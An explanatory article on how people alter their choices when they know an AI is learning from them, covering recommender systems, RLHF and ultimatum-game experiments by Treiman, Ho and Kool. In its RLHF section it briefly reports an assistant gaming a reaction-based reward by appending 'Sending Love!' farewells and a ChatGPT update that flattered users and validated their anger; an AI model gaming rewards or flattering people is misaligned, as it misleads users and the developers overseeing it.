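# How people's choices change when they train an AI, and what this means for recommender and decision-support systems

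## How AI systems learn from choices, and what counts as a baseline preference

Many AI systems infer what people want from records of their choices. Music services log plays and skips, hospital software may draw on thousands of past treatment decisions, and chat assistant companies collect ratings of answers. The inference is straightforward if people choose as they would if no AI were learning from them, but experiments show that they sometimes choose differently when they know one is. Once a system starts giving advice, the advice also changes the choices it learns from next.

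### From clicks, decisions and ratings to preferences

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user, usually by learning from past behaviour. Researchers divide that behaviour into explicit feedback, such as a star rating or a "like", and implicit feedback, such as a click, a purchase or time spent watching. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, since people produce it just by using the service, but it is harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes, for example, that a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and a user who did not interact with an item may never have seen it.

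Recommender systems usually turn this record into predictions through collaborative filtering, which assumes that similar users like similar things. One version, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. As *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains, the predicted rating is the inner product of the two lists, which the software calculates by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a listener has the numbers (0.9, 0.1) and a new song has (0.8, 0.3). The prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A song with (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.18, so the first song ranks higher. The software adjusts the numbers until the products match the recorded ratings or plays as closely as possible. One more play therefore changes the listener's own numbers, which changes the estimates for that song and every other song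 of the same kind.

Social feeds often predict actions instead of ratings. The social network X's documentation, updated in May 2026, describes a model that estimates how likely a user is to take each of 15 actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering on it or blocking its author. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking. In a made-up example, the weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −20 for a block. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.5% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. A more provocative post, with chances of 5%, 6% and 0.5%, scores 0.25 and ranks higher. Whoever sets the weights decides how much a reply counts as a sign that the user wants the post.

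A decision-support system is software that advises a person who then makes the decision. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, mention doctors choosing a patient's care, judges granting bail and officials allocating resources for homeless people. Such a system can learn from records of past cases, each containing the facts and the professional's decision. If doctors admitted 80 of the last 100 patients with a certain set of symptoms, a simple model gives the next such patient a 0.8 probability of admission and may recommend it. Other systems learn from outcomes, such as whether a defendant came back to court, but a person's earlier decision still determined which outcomes could be observed. Treiman and her co-authors raise the possibility that doctors might train such a system to validate their own diagnoses.

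Chat assistants learn from ratings, mostly through a method that goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard statistical model, in which each answer has a hidden score *r* and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

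P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If raters prefer answer A to answer B in 73% of comparisons, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probability, which depends only on the difference between them. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such comparisons. They then train the assistant to give answers with high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the assistant they started with.

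Some companies also use reactions from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. In a live test, the version of the assistant that put most weight on this prediction received 28% more Love reactions than the version without it. But users often give this reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and under strong optimisation the assistant began to add farewells like "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure in ChatGPT, where a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped make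 the model flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Unlike these users, paid raters follow written guidelines and presumably know that their ratings will train a model, so the developers have no record of how the same people would judge answers if their ratings weren't used for training.

### Revealed preference and the exogeneity assumption

All these methods rely on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do rather than what they say. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to study consumers, since economists could observe their purchases but not their satisfaction.

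Recommender systems usually also rely on the assumption that user behaviour is exogenous, as Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. This means that a user's reaction to an item depends only on the item, not on the algorithm that shows it or learns from the reaction. A person who would like a given video with probability 0.3 under one algorithm would like it with probability 0.3 under any other. The assumption is convenient for a company because, if it holds, data gathered under last year's algorithm remain valid for training this year's.

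Choices can be mistaken or impulsive and still satisfy exogeneity. Someone who hits the wrong button once in fifty clicks does so whatever the algorithm, and with enough data these errors matter little. Someone who cannot resist an outrageous headline, and regrets it afterwards, may also react the same way under every algorithm. The assumption fails when the reaction depends on the learning itself, as when a user skips a video because of what the service would infer from a full viewing. Collecting more of the same data does not fix this, because the additional skips have the same cause.

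### Three meanings of "what the person really wants"

Cen and colleagues give the example of a Spotify user who enjoys a guilty-pleasure song but ignores it for fear of getting too many similar ones. What this user "really wants" can mean at least three things.

Baseline behaviour here means what a person chooses when told nothing about an AI learning from the choice, and a baseline preference is the preference that would explain that behaviour. The training shift is the difference between baseline behaviour and what the person chooses in the same situation when they know an AI is learning from them. Researchers can estimate the average shift by telling a random half of their participants about the AI and comparing the two halves. They then have to rule out a demand effect, in which participants change their behaviour to do what they think the experimenter wants. People who have heard nothing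 about an AI may also assume that one is there. For example, a listener who has streamed music for ten years may skip a song out of habit. Cen and colleagues expected some of this in their control group, and note that it would make the effect they measured look smaller than it is.

The second meaning excludes such habits by definition. A naive user picks the response that is best for them now, ignoring what the system will learn from it, so a naive listener who enjoys the song plays it to the end. A strategic user may skip the song, because they pick responses partly to influence what the system will show later. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and proposed the term "intentional implicit feedback" for such strategic behaviour. Their opening example is a student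 who quickly skips videos she typically enjoys, hoping the app will offer something different.

According to Cen and colleagues, platforms typically treat the naive user's choice as the ground truth about taste. But the naive user is part of a theoretical model and cannot be observed directly. The concept is also hard to apply to buttons such as "like". Pressing "like" is largely a way to send a message to the system or to other people. It does not make the song sound better, so a listener who ignored the system's learning would often have no reason to press it.

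Third, what the listener wants can be what they would endorse on reflection. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, treat people's stated preferences as a stand-in for what they would choose after careful thought. The 20 young Americans they interviewed wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers had left out four people who showed no gap between the two, so the study cannot show how common the gap is. On reflection, our listener might want to hear the song about once a month, or to spend the time on music they do not know yet, and neither a play nor a skip can express that.

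So the same person may skip the song at baseline, play it as a naive user, and on reflection ask for it now and then. Some services have begun to offer controls that let listeners play a song without asking for more like it. Spotify builds what it calls a taste profile from searching, listening, skipping and saving, and since October 2025 listeners have been able to exclude a single track from it, which reduces the track's influence on later recommendations. Hiding a track from a playlist does not change the profile, according to Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*.

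### The ultimatum game

Skipping a song has no obvious dollar value, so it is hard to tell how much a person cares about teaching the system. Treiman and colleagues therefore used the ultimatum game, which economists have studied since the early 1980s. In their version, two players divide $10. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. Both receive the proposed amounts if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise.

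If the proposer offers $2 and would keep $8, the responder earns $2 by accepting and nothing by rejecting. In a single round with a stranger, rejecting cannot lead to a better offer later, so a responder who cared only about their own money would accept any offer above zero. But real responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that a low offer feels like an insult, and the angry responder gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer. Under most other explanations, too, the responder cares about something besides their own payment, such as how fairly the money is split.

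A naive responder is not necessarily greedy. Someone who gives no thought to any AI may still turn down $2 in anger, and that refusal is part of their baseline behaviour. In an invented example, 60% of people accept $2 when they have heard nothing about an AI, and 45% accept it when they know that one is learning. The training shift is then a fall of 15 percentage points. The 40% who refuse in the first group are showing baseline behaviour, so they don't count towards the shift. Reflection might change the figure again, since some of those who refused would later wish they had taken the money.

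### The argument in four premises

Treiman and colleagues conclude from their experiments that AI algorithms need "to account for their influence on behavior when recommending choices". The argument for this can be set out in four premises.

1. AI systems infer people's preferences from behaviour recorded while the systems are learning.
2. Knowing this changes the behaviour.
3. The changed behaviour differs from what the person wants outside training.
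4. The system then advises as if it did not differ.

Systems that learn from people's choices need to estimate how much their own presence influenced a choice before they treat it as a sign of preference.

The second premise is a causal claim, which the ultimatum game tests directly. Treiman and colleagues found that people rejected more low offers when they knew their answers would train an AI. The third premise depends on what "wants" means. If it means the baseline preference, the premise adds little to the second, because a change in behaviour is already a departure from the baseline. If it means what the person would endorse on reflection, the premise is a separate claim, because someone might reject a low offer in order to teach the AI and stand by that decision afterwards. The fourth premise describes a system that applies the exogeneity assumption in its calculations, whether or not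 its builders believe it.

In the song example, the listener skips the song because the service is recording their choices. The service then lowers its estimate of how much they like that song and similar ones, and stops playing a song they would have been glad to hear once a month. A service that modelled its own effect on people's choices would allow that the listener may have skipped the song because they disliked it or because they feared getting more of it.

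People can also change their behaviour without knowing that anything is learning from them. If the service stops playing a kind of music, the listener plays less of it, and the next round of data seems to confirm the service's low estimate of how much they like it. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the behaviour it is later trained on. In time the listener may lose the taste for that music altogether. That would be an induced preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by the system's own recommendations. Even a perfect record of the listener's baseline behaviour would then describe a preference that the service had helped to create.

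## Ultimatum-game experiments on training an AI

Lauren Treiman, then a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis, got the idea for her ultimatum-game experiments from her social media feed. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, she swipes past some videos so that the app will show her fewer like them. She ran the experiments with her advisers, the computer scientist Chien-Ju Ho and the psychologist Wouter Kool.

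### Experiment 1: an AI the participant expects to meet

For their first experiment, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded four who had refreshed the page and seen both versions of the instructions. They randomly assigned 110 of the rest to train an AI and 103 to a control group that heard nothing about training. Everyone knew there would be a follow-up session within a few weeks. The training group also read that their choices would train an AI they would meet in the follow-up session. The researchers did not tell them what the training would involve.

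Each participant played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with a human partner and 12 with an AI. An icon showed for two seconds whether the partner was a human or an AI, and then the offer appeared as a sentence such as "I get $6 and you get $4". Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and both kinds of partner made the same offers. In every round, the trainers saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". Participants had no time limit for answering, and the session lasted about six minutes.

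The sums at stake were much smaller than the offers. At the end, the computer drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Accepting $2 was therefore worth 10 cents, and only if that round was drawn. If each amount appeared four times, a participant who accepted everything could expect a bonus of 17.5 cents, and one who refused every offer of $1, $2 or $3 could expect 12.5 cents. Refusing all the low offers cost five cents on average, compared with a basic payment of about 85 cents for the session. The follow-up session would pay 15%, so a trainer who had taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $2 could gain 45 cents from the round drawn.

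Following earlier research, Treiman and her co-authors counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair. Both groups accepted far more fair offers than unfair ones (F(1, 211) = 592, *p* < 0.001). The trainers accepted fewer unfair offers than the controls did (t(196) = 2.62, *p* = 0.01), but the two groups hardly differed on fair offers (t(200) = −0.55, *p* = 0.58). In the comparisons between groups, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if hearing about the training had no effect.

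An analysis of variance, which compares group averages, showed that trainers accepted fewer offers overall (F(1, 211) = 4.23, p = 0.04) and that the gap was wider for unfair offers than for fair ones (F(1, 211) = 8.97, p = 0.003). The researchers also fitted a regression to the individual decisions, allowing for differences in how readily people accept offers. There, the overall difference just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (β = −0.37, p = 0.064), but trainers' decisions still depended more on the amount offered than other participants' decisions did (β = 0.17, p = 0.0018). The evidence that trainers treat low offers differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are less willing to accept offers in general.

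Treiman and her co-authors report acceptance rates only in a graph, so the training shift in percentage points has to be read from it. Based on the t statistic and group sizes, the groups' average acceptance of unfair offers differed by roughly 0.36 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much individual participants vary. That is a modest effect, and many trainers must have accepted more low offers than the average control participant did.

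### Experiment 2: an AI that only strangers will meet

The trainers in Experiment 1 had a selfish reason to refuse low offers, since they expected to face the AI themselves with more money at stake. For Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 339 new participants, excluded three, and added a third group. 127 people trained an AI for themselves under the same instructions as before, 107 trained one for others, and 101 served as controls. These groups total 335, one fewer than the 336 people left after the exclusions. Those training an AI for others read that other participants would face it but they never would.

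The table compares the groups. Gaps are in standard deviations, calculated roughly from the published t statistics and group sizes. In the first three rows, a positive gap means that controls accepted more.

| Comparison | Unfair offers ($1–$3) | Fair offers ($4–$6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: controls and trainers | t = 2.62, p = 0.01; gap 0.36 | t = −0.55, p = 0.58; gap −0.08 |
| Experiment 2: controls and training for self | t = 4.67, p < 0.001; gap 0.62 | t = 3.55, p < 0.001; gap 0.47 |
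| Experiment 2: controls and training for others | t = 4.99, p < 0.001; gap 0.69 | t = 2.08, p = 0.04; gap 0.29 |
| Experiment 2: the two training groups | t = −0.39, p = 0.69; gap 0.05 either way | t = 1.34, p = 0.18; gap 0.18 either way |

People who trained an AI for strangers refused low offers about as often as people who trained one for themselves. In the regression, both training groups accepted fewer offers than the controls (β = −1.69 for self and −1.55 for others, both p < 0.001), and the difference between the two groups was small (β = −0.14, p = 0.70). The amount offered also affected both groups' choices more than it affected the controls' (β = 0.25, p = 0.045 for self; β = 0.46, p < 0.001 for others).

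So people's choices can shift even when they don't expect to meet the AI they are training. Expecting to meet it could still add to the shift. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but with groups of this size, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly half the shift. Participants who trained the AI for strangers may not have acted purely out of generosity either, since they may have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them.

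### The $4 offers

The two experiments had different results for offers of $4. In Experiment 1, trainers and controls accepted these offers equally often. In Experiment 2, controls accepted them more often than either training group did, but this was not the case for offers of $5 or $6. Treiman and colleagues think the $4 offers explain why the training groups in Experiment 2 accepted fewer "fair" offers overall. They base this on the plotted acceptance rates and report no separate test for $4.

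The researchers class an offer of $4 as fair by convention, although the proposer still keeps $6. Someone who wants to teach an AI to split the money equally has a reason to refuse $4, and that refusal may matter more than several refusals of $2. Suppose the AI learns how often people accept each amount and then makes whichever offer earns it the most on average. The acceptance rates in the next table are invented.

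| Offer | The AI keeps | No training shift | Shift at $2 and $3 only | Shift at $4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $8 | 50% accept, AI earns $4.00 | 35%, $2.80 | 35%, $2.80 |
| $3 | $7 | 70% accept, AI earns $4.90 | 55%, $3.85 | 55%, $3.85 |
| $4 | $6 | 90% accept, AI earns $5.40 | 90%, $5.40 | 80%, $4.80 |
| $5 | $5 | 100% accept, AI earns $5.00 | 100%, $5.00 | 100%, $5.00 |

If people respond to offers as they would when not training an AI, this AI offers $4, because that offer earns it the most, $5.40 on average. If the trainers refuse more offers of $2 and $3, as in Experiment 1, they give up money without changing the AI's offer. If they also refuse more offers of $4, as in Experiment 2, its most profitable offer becomes $5.

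The instructions don't explain why the experiments disagree about $4 offers, since people who trained for themselves in Experiment 2 did the same task as the trainers in Experiment 1. The shift for unfair offers was also larger in Experiment 2 (0.62 standard deviations against 0.36), but samples of this size can easily differ by that much through chance. Both experiments support a shift at $1 to $3, but only one supports a shift at $4.

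### Human and AI partners

Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made little difference. In Experiment 1, the effect was close to significant in the regression (β = −0.11, p = 0.051) but not in the analysis of variance (F(1, 211) = 1.82, p = 0.18). Experiment 2, which had more participants, found no significant effect in either analysis (β = 0.06, p = 0.52; F(1, 331) = 0.011, p = 0.91). The type of partner also did not change how people reacted to the size or fairness of an offer in either experiment.

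This surprised the researchers, because most earlier studies had found that people accept more unfair offers from a computer than from a person, and at least one had found the reverse. They suggest that the human partner may not have made participants angry because it was only an anonymous silhouette, whereas in some laboratory studies an actor sat opposite the participant. They also suggest that people may be less engaged online, although these participants did respond to the size of the offer and to being told they were training an AI.

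Other studies have also had mixed results. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that players generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games, including an ultimatum game.

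The shift in people's choices when they train an AI does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. The control and training groups both played half their rounds against an AI, so a general dislike of machines, or indifference to them, would have affected both. The groups differed in what they had been told about the training and in the on-screen reminders.

### The five studies published in 2024

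A year later, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported five studies. In all of them, people who believed they were training an AI changed their behaviour to make it propose fair splits, whether or not they could benefit. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

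The five experiments probably include the two from 2023, so it is safer to count five in all, not seven. Descriptions of the newer research begin with the same two designs, one in which the trainers would meet the AI and one in which only other people would. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, the follow-up session was mainly meant to make participants care about the AI, and the paper omits its results. Follow-up sessions became central to the 2024 paper. Experiment 2 had 336 participants, slightly above the university's range, but that range is only approximate.

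In one of at least two new designs, the researchers removed the webcam picture because it might have made people behave more fairly by making them feel watched. The trainers still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology. The picture is therefore unlikely to have caused the shift, but this result does not rule out a demand effect. The trainers still knew that their answers would be used to train an AI, and they could guess that the researchers were interested in what they would teach it.

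In another version, the trainers read that nobody in the study would encounter the AI. The results were again very similar, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people refuse low offers to help the next participant, since no later participant would encounter the AI. The trainers may have been thinking of people outside the study, or the mere mention of training may have made fairness more important to them.

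### The follow-up session

Two or three days after a first session of about five minutes, participants played the game again. This time, the researchers told them explicitly that no AI would learn from their answers. The former trainers still refused more low offers than the former controls, which suggests that they weren't refusing only to teach the AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new routine "had become habitual".

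Refusing an offer may also have cost more in the follow-up session. The 2023 instructions promised a 15% bonus in that session, and at that rate refusing $2 costs 30 cents if the computer draws that round for payment, three times as much as before. The former trainers would then have had one fewer reason to refuse, as well as more money to lose by refusing.

The comparison between former trainers and former controls is as fair as it was in the first session only if the same kinds of people returned from both groups. For example, if trainers who liked the idea of teaching an AI were both more likely to return and stricter about low offers, the shift would look more lasting than it was.

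### Is it a habit?

Psychologists use the word "habit" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a link between a situation and a response that is learned through repetition. The situation then triggers the response more or less automatically, even when the response no longer serves its purpose. In a classic test, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for sugar, then make the sugar repellent by pairing it with nausea. A rat that was pressing to get sugar soon presses less, but one that has had much more practice often keeps pressing, and psychologists call that behaviour habitual.

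The follow-up session resembles this test. Telling people that no AI was learning removed one purpose of refusing, as nausea removes the appeal of sugar, but they refused anyway. Kool told the university that "the behavior continued even when it was not called for anymore". The game also looked familiar, so the cues that could trigger the old response were still present.

But the announcement did not remove other reasons for refusing. Responders could still turn down $2 to punish a greedy proposer, whereas a rat has no comparable reason to press a lever for sugar that makes it sick. Trainers had also seen only about a dozen unfair offers, in one sitting, with unlimited time to think about each. Everyday habits, such as taking a pill after breakfast, usually need weeks of repetition. The evidence for habit would be stronger if former trainers refused faster than other people, or kept refusing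 when distracted or in a hurry.

A simpler explanation is that participants remembered the rule they had used earlier. There were only six different offers, and a rule such as "nothing under $4" is easy to remember for three days. Someone who worked out that rule while training the AI might reuse it later to avoid deciding again. This would be a habit in the everyday sense, but the person would be recalling a decision and could easily revise it if they had a reason to.

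A wish to be consistent could have the same effect. A person who refused $2 on Monday may feel foolish accepting it on Thursday, especially if the refusal felt like a matter of principle. However, the announcement let former trainers tell themselves that they had refused only for the AI's sake, which gave them an excuse to change their minds. The wish to be consistent would therefore most affect people who had refused simply because they thought the offer was bad, and had never thought of refusing as teaching.

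The training may also have changed what people consider fair. Trainers have to think, perhaps for the first time, about which offers an AI ought to make, and may decide that $3 out of $10 is less fair than they had thought. Some evidence suggests that such views can change quickly. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes an experiment that measured people's refusals in an ultimatum game before and after they learned another person's preferences. As the title indicates, people can learn to object to unequal splits, including those that favour themselves. The trainers in St. Louis had no other person's preferences to learn from, so any change in their views would have had to come from their own reasoning.

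Disappointment is another possible explanation, at least for people who expected to play with the AI they had trained. Having taught it to be fair, they might find a $2 offer more insulting than they did the first time. Disappointment should mostly affect how people respond to offers from the AI, whereas memory or a new view of fairness should also affect how they respond to offers from human partners.

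Most of these explanations predict the same refusals when people play the same game again, but a different game could separate them. For example, former trainers could return to divide $20 instead of $10 and receive an offer of $4. Those who have only learned to accept $4, whether from habit or memory, will take it, while those who now think a fifth of the total is unfair will refuse. People in the second group should also make more generous offers as proposers and disapprove of low offers between strangers. To tell habit from memory, researchers could change the look of the game, which should weaken a habit but not a remembered rule.

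Why people keep refusing unfair offers after training an AI matters for any system that later learns from them. If training has changed their view of fairness, their baseline preference has changed, and a system that learns the new one describes them correctly. If they are acting from habit, a system that treats their refusals as a considered view of fairness will be wrong. In either case, a company cannot recover people's original baseline by switching off the learning and observing the same people a few days later. It would have to compare them with people who never knew they were training anything.

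Taking advice from an AI can also have lasting effects. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it.

### Stakes, samples and what the AI would learn

The small stakes are an obvious weakness. WashU describes fairness as costing the players "a few bucks", but under the 5% bonus rule the actual cost was a few cents. Refusing every unfair offer would cost a player five cents on average, so trainers who refused an extra 15% of all unfair offers would lose another 0.75 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that people accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger. They propose raising the stakes gradually to find the point at which personal gain outweighs the wish to teach.

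The game's low stakes matter more for some systems than for others. Someone who skips an enjoyable song also gives up very little, so in this respect the game resembles the use of a recommender system quite well. A doctor who changed a treatment decision to teach the hospital's software would risk a patient's health, and a game played for cents gives little reason to think that many doctors would do so.

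The samples and setting also limit the findings. Participants in the 2023 experiments were paid volunteers from one website, with an average age of about 38. They encountered the AI in a short task, and the researchers reminded the trainers in every round that it was learning. Most people who train a recommender system get no such reminder, and many may never think about the training. A later experiment by the same team, reported in *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), found the shift only in people who chose to read how their data would be used.

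The trainers did not know how the AI would use their choices either. An AI designed to maximise its own earnings would learn the lowest offers worth making, as in the example with the $4 offers, so refusing low offers is a sensible way to train it to offer more. If the AI were designed to reduce the responder's earnings, more refusals might only help it do so. The researchers expect that people would adapt to what they were told about the AI, and might punish more if they knew it was maximising its own earnings. The experiments therefore measure how people train an AI when they have to guess how it learns, and a company could change the result by explaining how its system learns.

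### Evidence from other tasks

Most people would agree about which choices in the ultimatum game are fairer. Treiman and her co-authors contrast the game with the allocation of donor kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency. Two doctors who both wanted to teach a system to be fair could train it in opposite directions. People do not always want to teach fairness, either. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launching it on Twitter, after users had deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Treiman has also suggested that people training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, leaving the car unprepared for a city where drivers often run yellow lights. This prediction is plausible, but experiments on dividing $10 do not test it.

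Treiman, Ho and Kool used the same game in their later studies, to examine how much people deliberate in *Do people think fast or slow when training AI?* (2025) and to study consent in the 2026 experiments. These studies add support for the original finding, but they come from the same three researchers and do not extend it to another task.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) is an earlier, independent study of how people change their behaviour when training an AI, although the St. Louis team believed in 2023 that theirs was the first. It used a different game, the dictator game, in which one person divides the money and the other cannot refuse. The divisions trained an algorithm that would affect the earnings of later participants. People who knew this chose more equal splits, but only when the algorithm might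 also harm them.

The dictator-game result agrees with Experiment 1 but conflicts with Experiment 2, where people taught an AI that only strangers would meet. This may be because the games differ. Setting a fair example in the dictator game requires giving money away, whereas refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game also punishes a greedy partner, which some people find satisfying in itself. If so, Experiment 2 may be weaker evidence of concern for strangers than it seems, because people were already tempted to refuse low offers and teaching an AI gave them one more reason to do so.

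Outside the laboratory, *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied contributors to the photo site Unsplash whose pictures became training data for commercial AI. They could restrict access to their existing pictures, choose different subjects for new ones, or stop contributing. But a responder in the ultimatum game has to answer every offer, so the experiments cannot show how many people would prefer not to train the AI at all.

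## Why and when people choose differently for a learning machine

According to WashU, the researchers in the St. Louis experiments did not ask participants about their motives or strategies. The best clues to why participants refused low offers therefore come from comparing versions of the game in which different motives would lead to different choices.

### What each explanation predicts

People who trained an AI for strangers refused low offers about as often as people who trained one for themselves. If trainers were self-interested, only those who expected to meet the AI themselves should have refused more low offers.

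Concern for others could explain this, since strangers would benefit from a fairer AI. But the dictator-game study by Klockmann and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this concern is strong. Each of 161 dictators made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with a partner. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st on the dictator's behalf, which also counted towards the pair's pay. Dictators chose the option that favoured themselves 70.3% of the time when the algorithm would decide only for the current pair, and 71.1% of the time when they knew it would also decide for a future pair.

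Paying the dictators half of what the future dictator earned made little difference either (73.0%). The figure fell to 58.7% only when there was an even chance that this extra payment would depend on the future receiver's earnings instead. A dictator who cared only about their own expected income would still have chosen the selfish option in 80% of rounds, so money alone cannot explain the fall. The risk of ending up in the weaker position may have made the dictators think about the people in it. With only 30 to 34 dictators per group, though, the study could easily have missed a change of five percentage points. All the groups knew they were training an algorithm, so the comparison shows whether it matters whom the algorithm affects but does not measure the training shift.

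People may also teach an AI for strangers because they expect strangers to do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues suggested testing this by running the experiment as a single session. They later ran a version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI, which comes close to that test, and participants still changed their choices.

Another explanation is an intuitive dislike of unfairness, which leads people to refuse low offers before thinking about the money. Wouter Kool told the university that participants "could just be taking the easy way out". But the control group received the same low offers and presumably disliked them just as much. Intuition can therefore explain the difference between the groups only if hearing about the training strengthens the dislike or makes people less inclined to overrule it. For example, a few cents may seem less important to someone who thinks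 their choice will teach a machine.

Feeling watched could have a similar effect. The shift remained when the researchers removed the webcam picture, but people may still feel watched if they know a machine will study their answers.

Finally, there may be a demand effect, where participants do what they think the researchers want, since fairness is the obvious lesson to teach in a game about dividing money. Researchers could measure this by telling some participants outright that they expect more refusals, and others that they expect fewer. If even this hardly changed their answers, a vague guess about the researchers' wishes could not explain much of the shift.

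The table shows how a trainer with each motive would treat low offers, compared with someone who is not training an AI. The last column refers to experiments in which the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them.

| Motive | AI makes offers to strangers | AI makes offers, but nobody in the study meets it | AI answers people's offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | No difference | No difference | Accept more if they will meet it |
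| Other people's earnings | Refuse more | No difference | Accept more |
| Expected reciprocity | Refuse more | No difference | Accept more |
| Stronger intuitive dislike of unfairness | Refuse more | Refuse more | Refuse more |
| Deliberate teaching of fairness | Refuse more | Refuse more | Refuse more |
| Feeling watched | Refuse more | Refuse more | Refuse more |
| Demand effect | Refuse more | Refuse more | Refuse more |
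| **What trainers did** | Refused more | Refused more | Refused low offers |

### Training an AI to answer offers

In the three experiments of *Do people think fast or slow when training AI?*, participants again decided whether to accept offers, but the AI they trained would play the responder. In a follow-up session, either they or other participants would propose splits to it, so an AI that had learned to accept low offers would benefit the proposers.

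Suppose the AI learns to accept the same minimum offer as its trainer. A trainer who accepts $2 earns $2 now and can later offer the AI $2 and keep $8. A trainer who holds out for $4 earns nothing from the $2 offer and can later keep only $6, so refusing costs $2 in each session.

The trainers rejected unfair offers anyway. This is strong evidence against self-interest as the motive, at least for people who understood what the AI would do. But participants had to see that their own refusals would teach the AI to refuse their offers later. Someone who missed this might have refused $2 because they expected better offers. A short practice round as proposer would make the consequences clearer, and if people still refused unfair offers afterwards, misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

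A wish to raise other people's earnings also doesn't explain the result well. When strangers were going to make proposals to the AI, trainers could have earned more for both the strangers and themselves by accepting every offer, but they refused low ones.

### Intuition or a deliberate lesson

Treiman, Ho and Kool conclude that people rely more on intuition when training AI. They describe rejecting unfair offers as an intuitive response in line with social norms, and accepting them as a deliberate choice to earn as much as possible now and later. Since the participants rejected the offers, they seem to have followed intuition.

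Other research supports part of this reasoning. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* tested people with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 54.3% of participants accepted an unfair offer, and those who did better on such questions were more likely to accept. In the second, 306 people responded to 20 offers each, and their scores again predicted how many they accepted. However, people's own ratings of how rationally or intuitively they think were not significantly related to their choices.

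These are correlations across people in the ordinary game, where no AI is being trained. Training adds a reason to refuse low offers that a careful thinker might find convincing. A trainer might reason that an AI that accepts $1 will encourage people to offer $1, decide that such an AI would be bad for the world, and refuse low offers even though she knows it will cost her money. She would have deliberated as much as someone who accepts everything, but her choices would look the same as those of someone who refused out of irritation.

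So the experiments are clearer evidence against self-interest than against deliberation. The paper's conclusion is easier to defend if deliberation means working out how to earn the most, but then "intuition" has to include every refusal on principle, even if the person thought hard about it.

Decision times from a different game offer some evidence against intuition. In the study by Klockmann and colleagues, dictators who risked getting the future receiver's share made fewer selfish choices and took longer to decide, averaging 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9 seconds for those who were sure of the future dictator's share. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and people may simply need more time when they have reasons on both sides.

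A direct test would put half of the trainers and half of the controls under time pressure and make the others wait before answering. The gap between trainers and controls should be wider under time pressure if the shift is intuitive, and wider after the wait if people are deliberately teaching. The control group is essential because time pressure may make people refuse more low offers even when they aren't training an AI.

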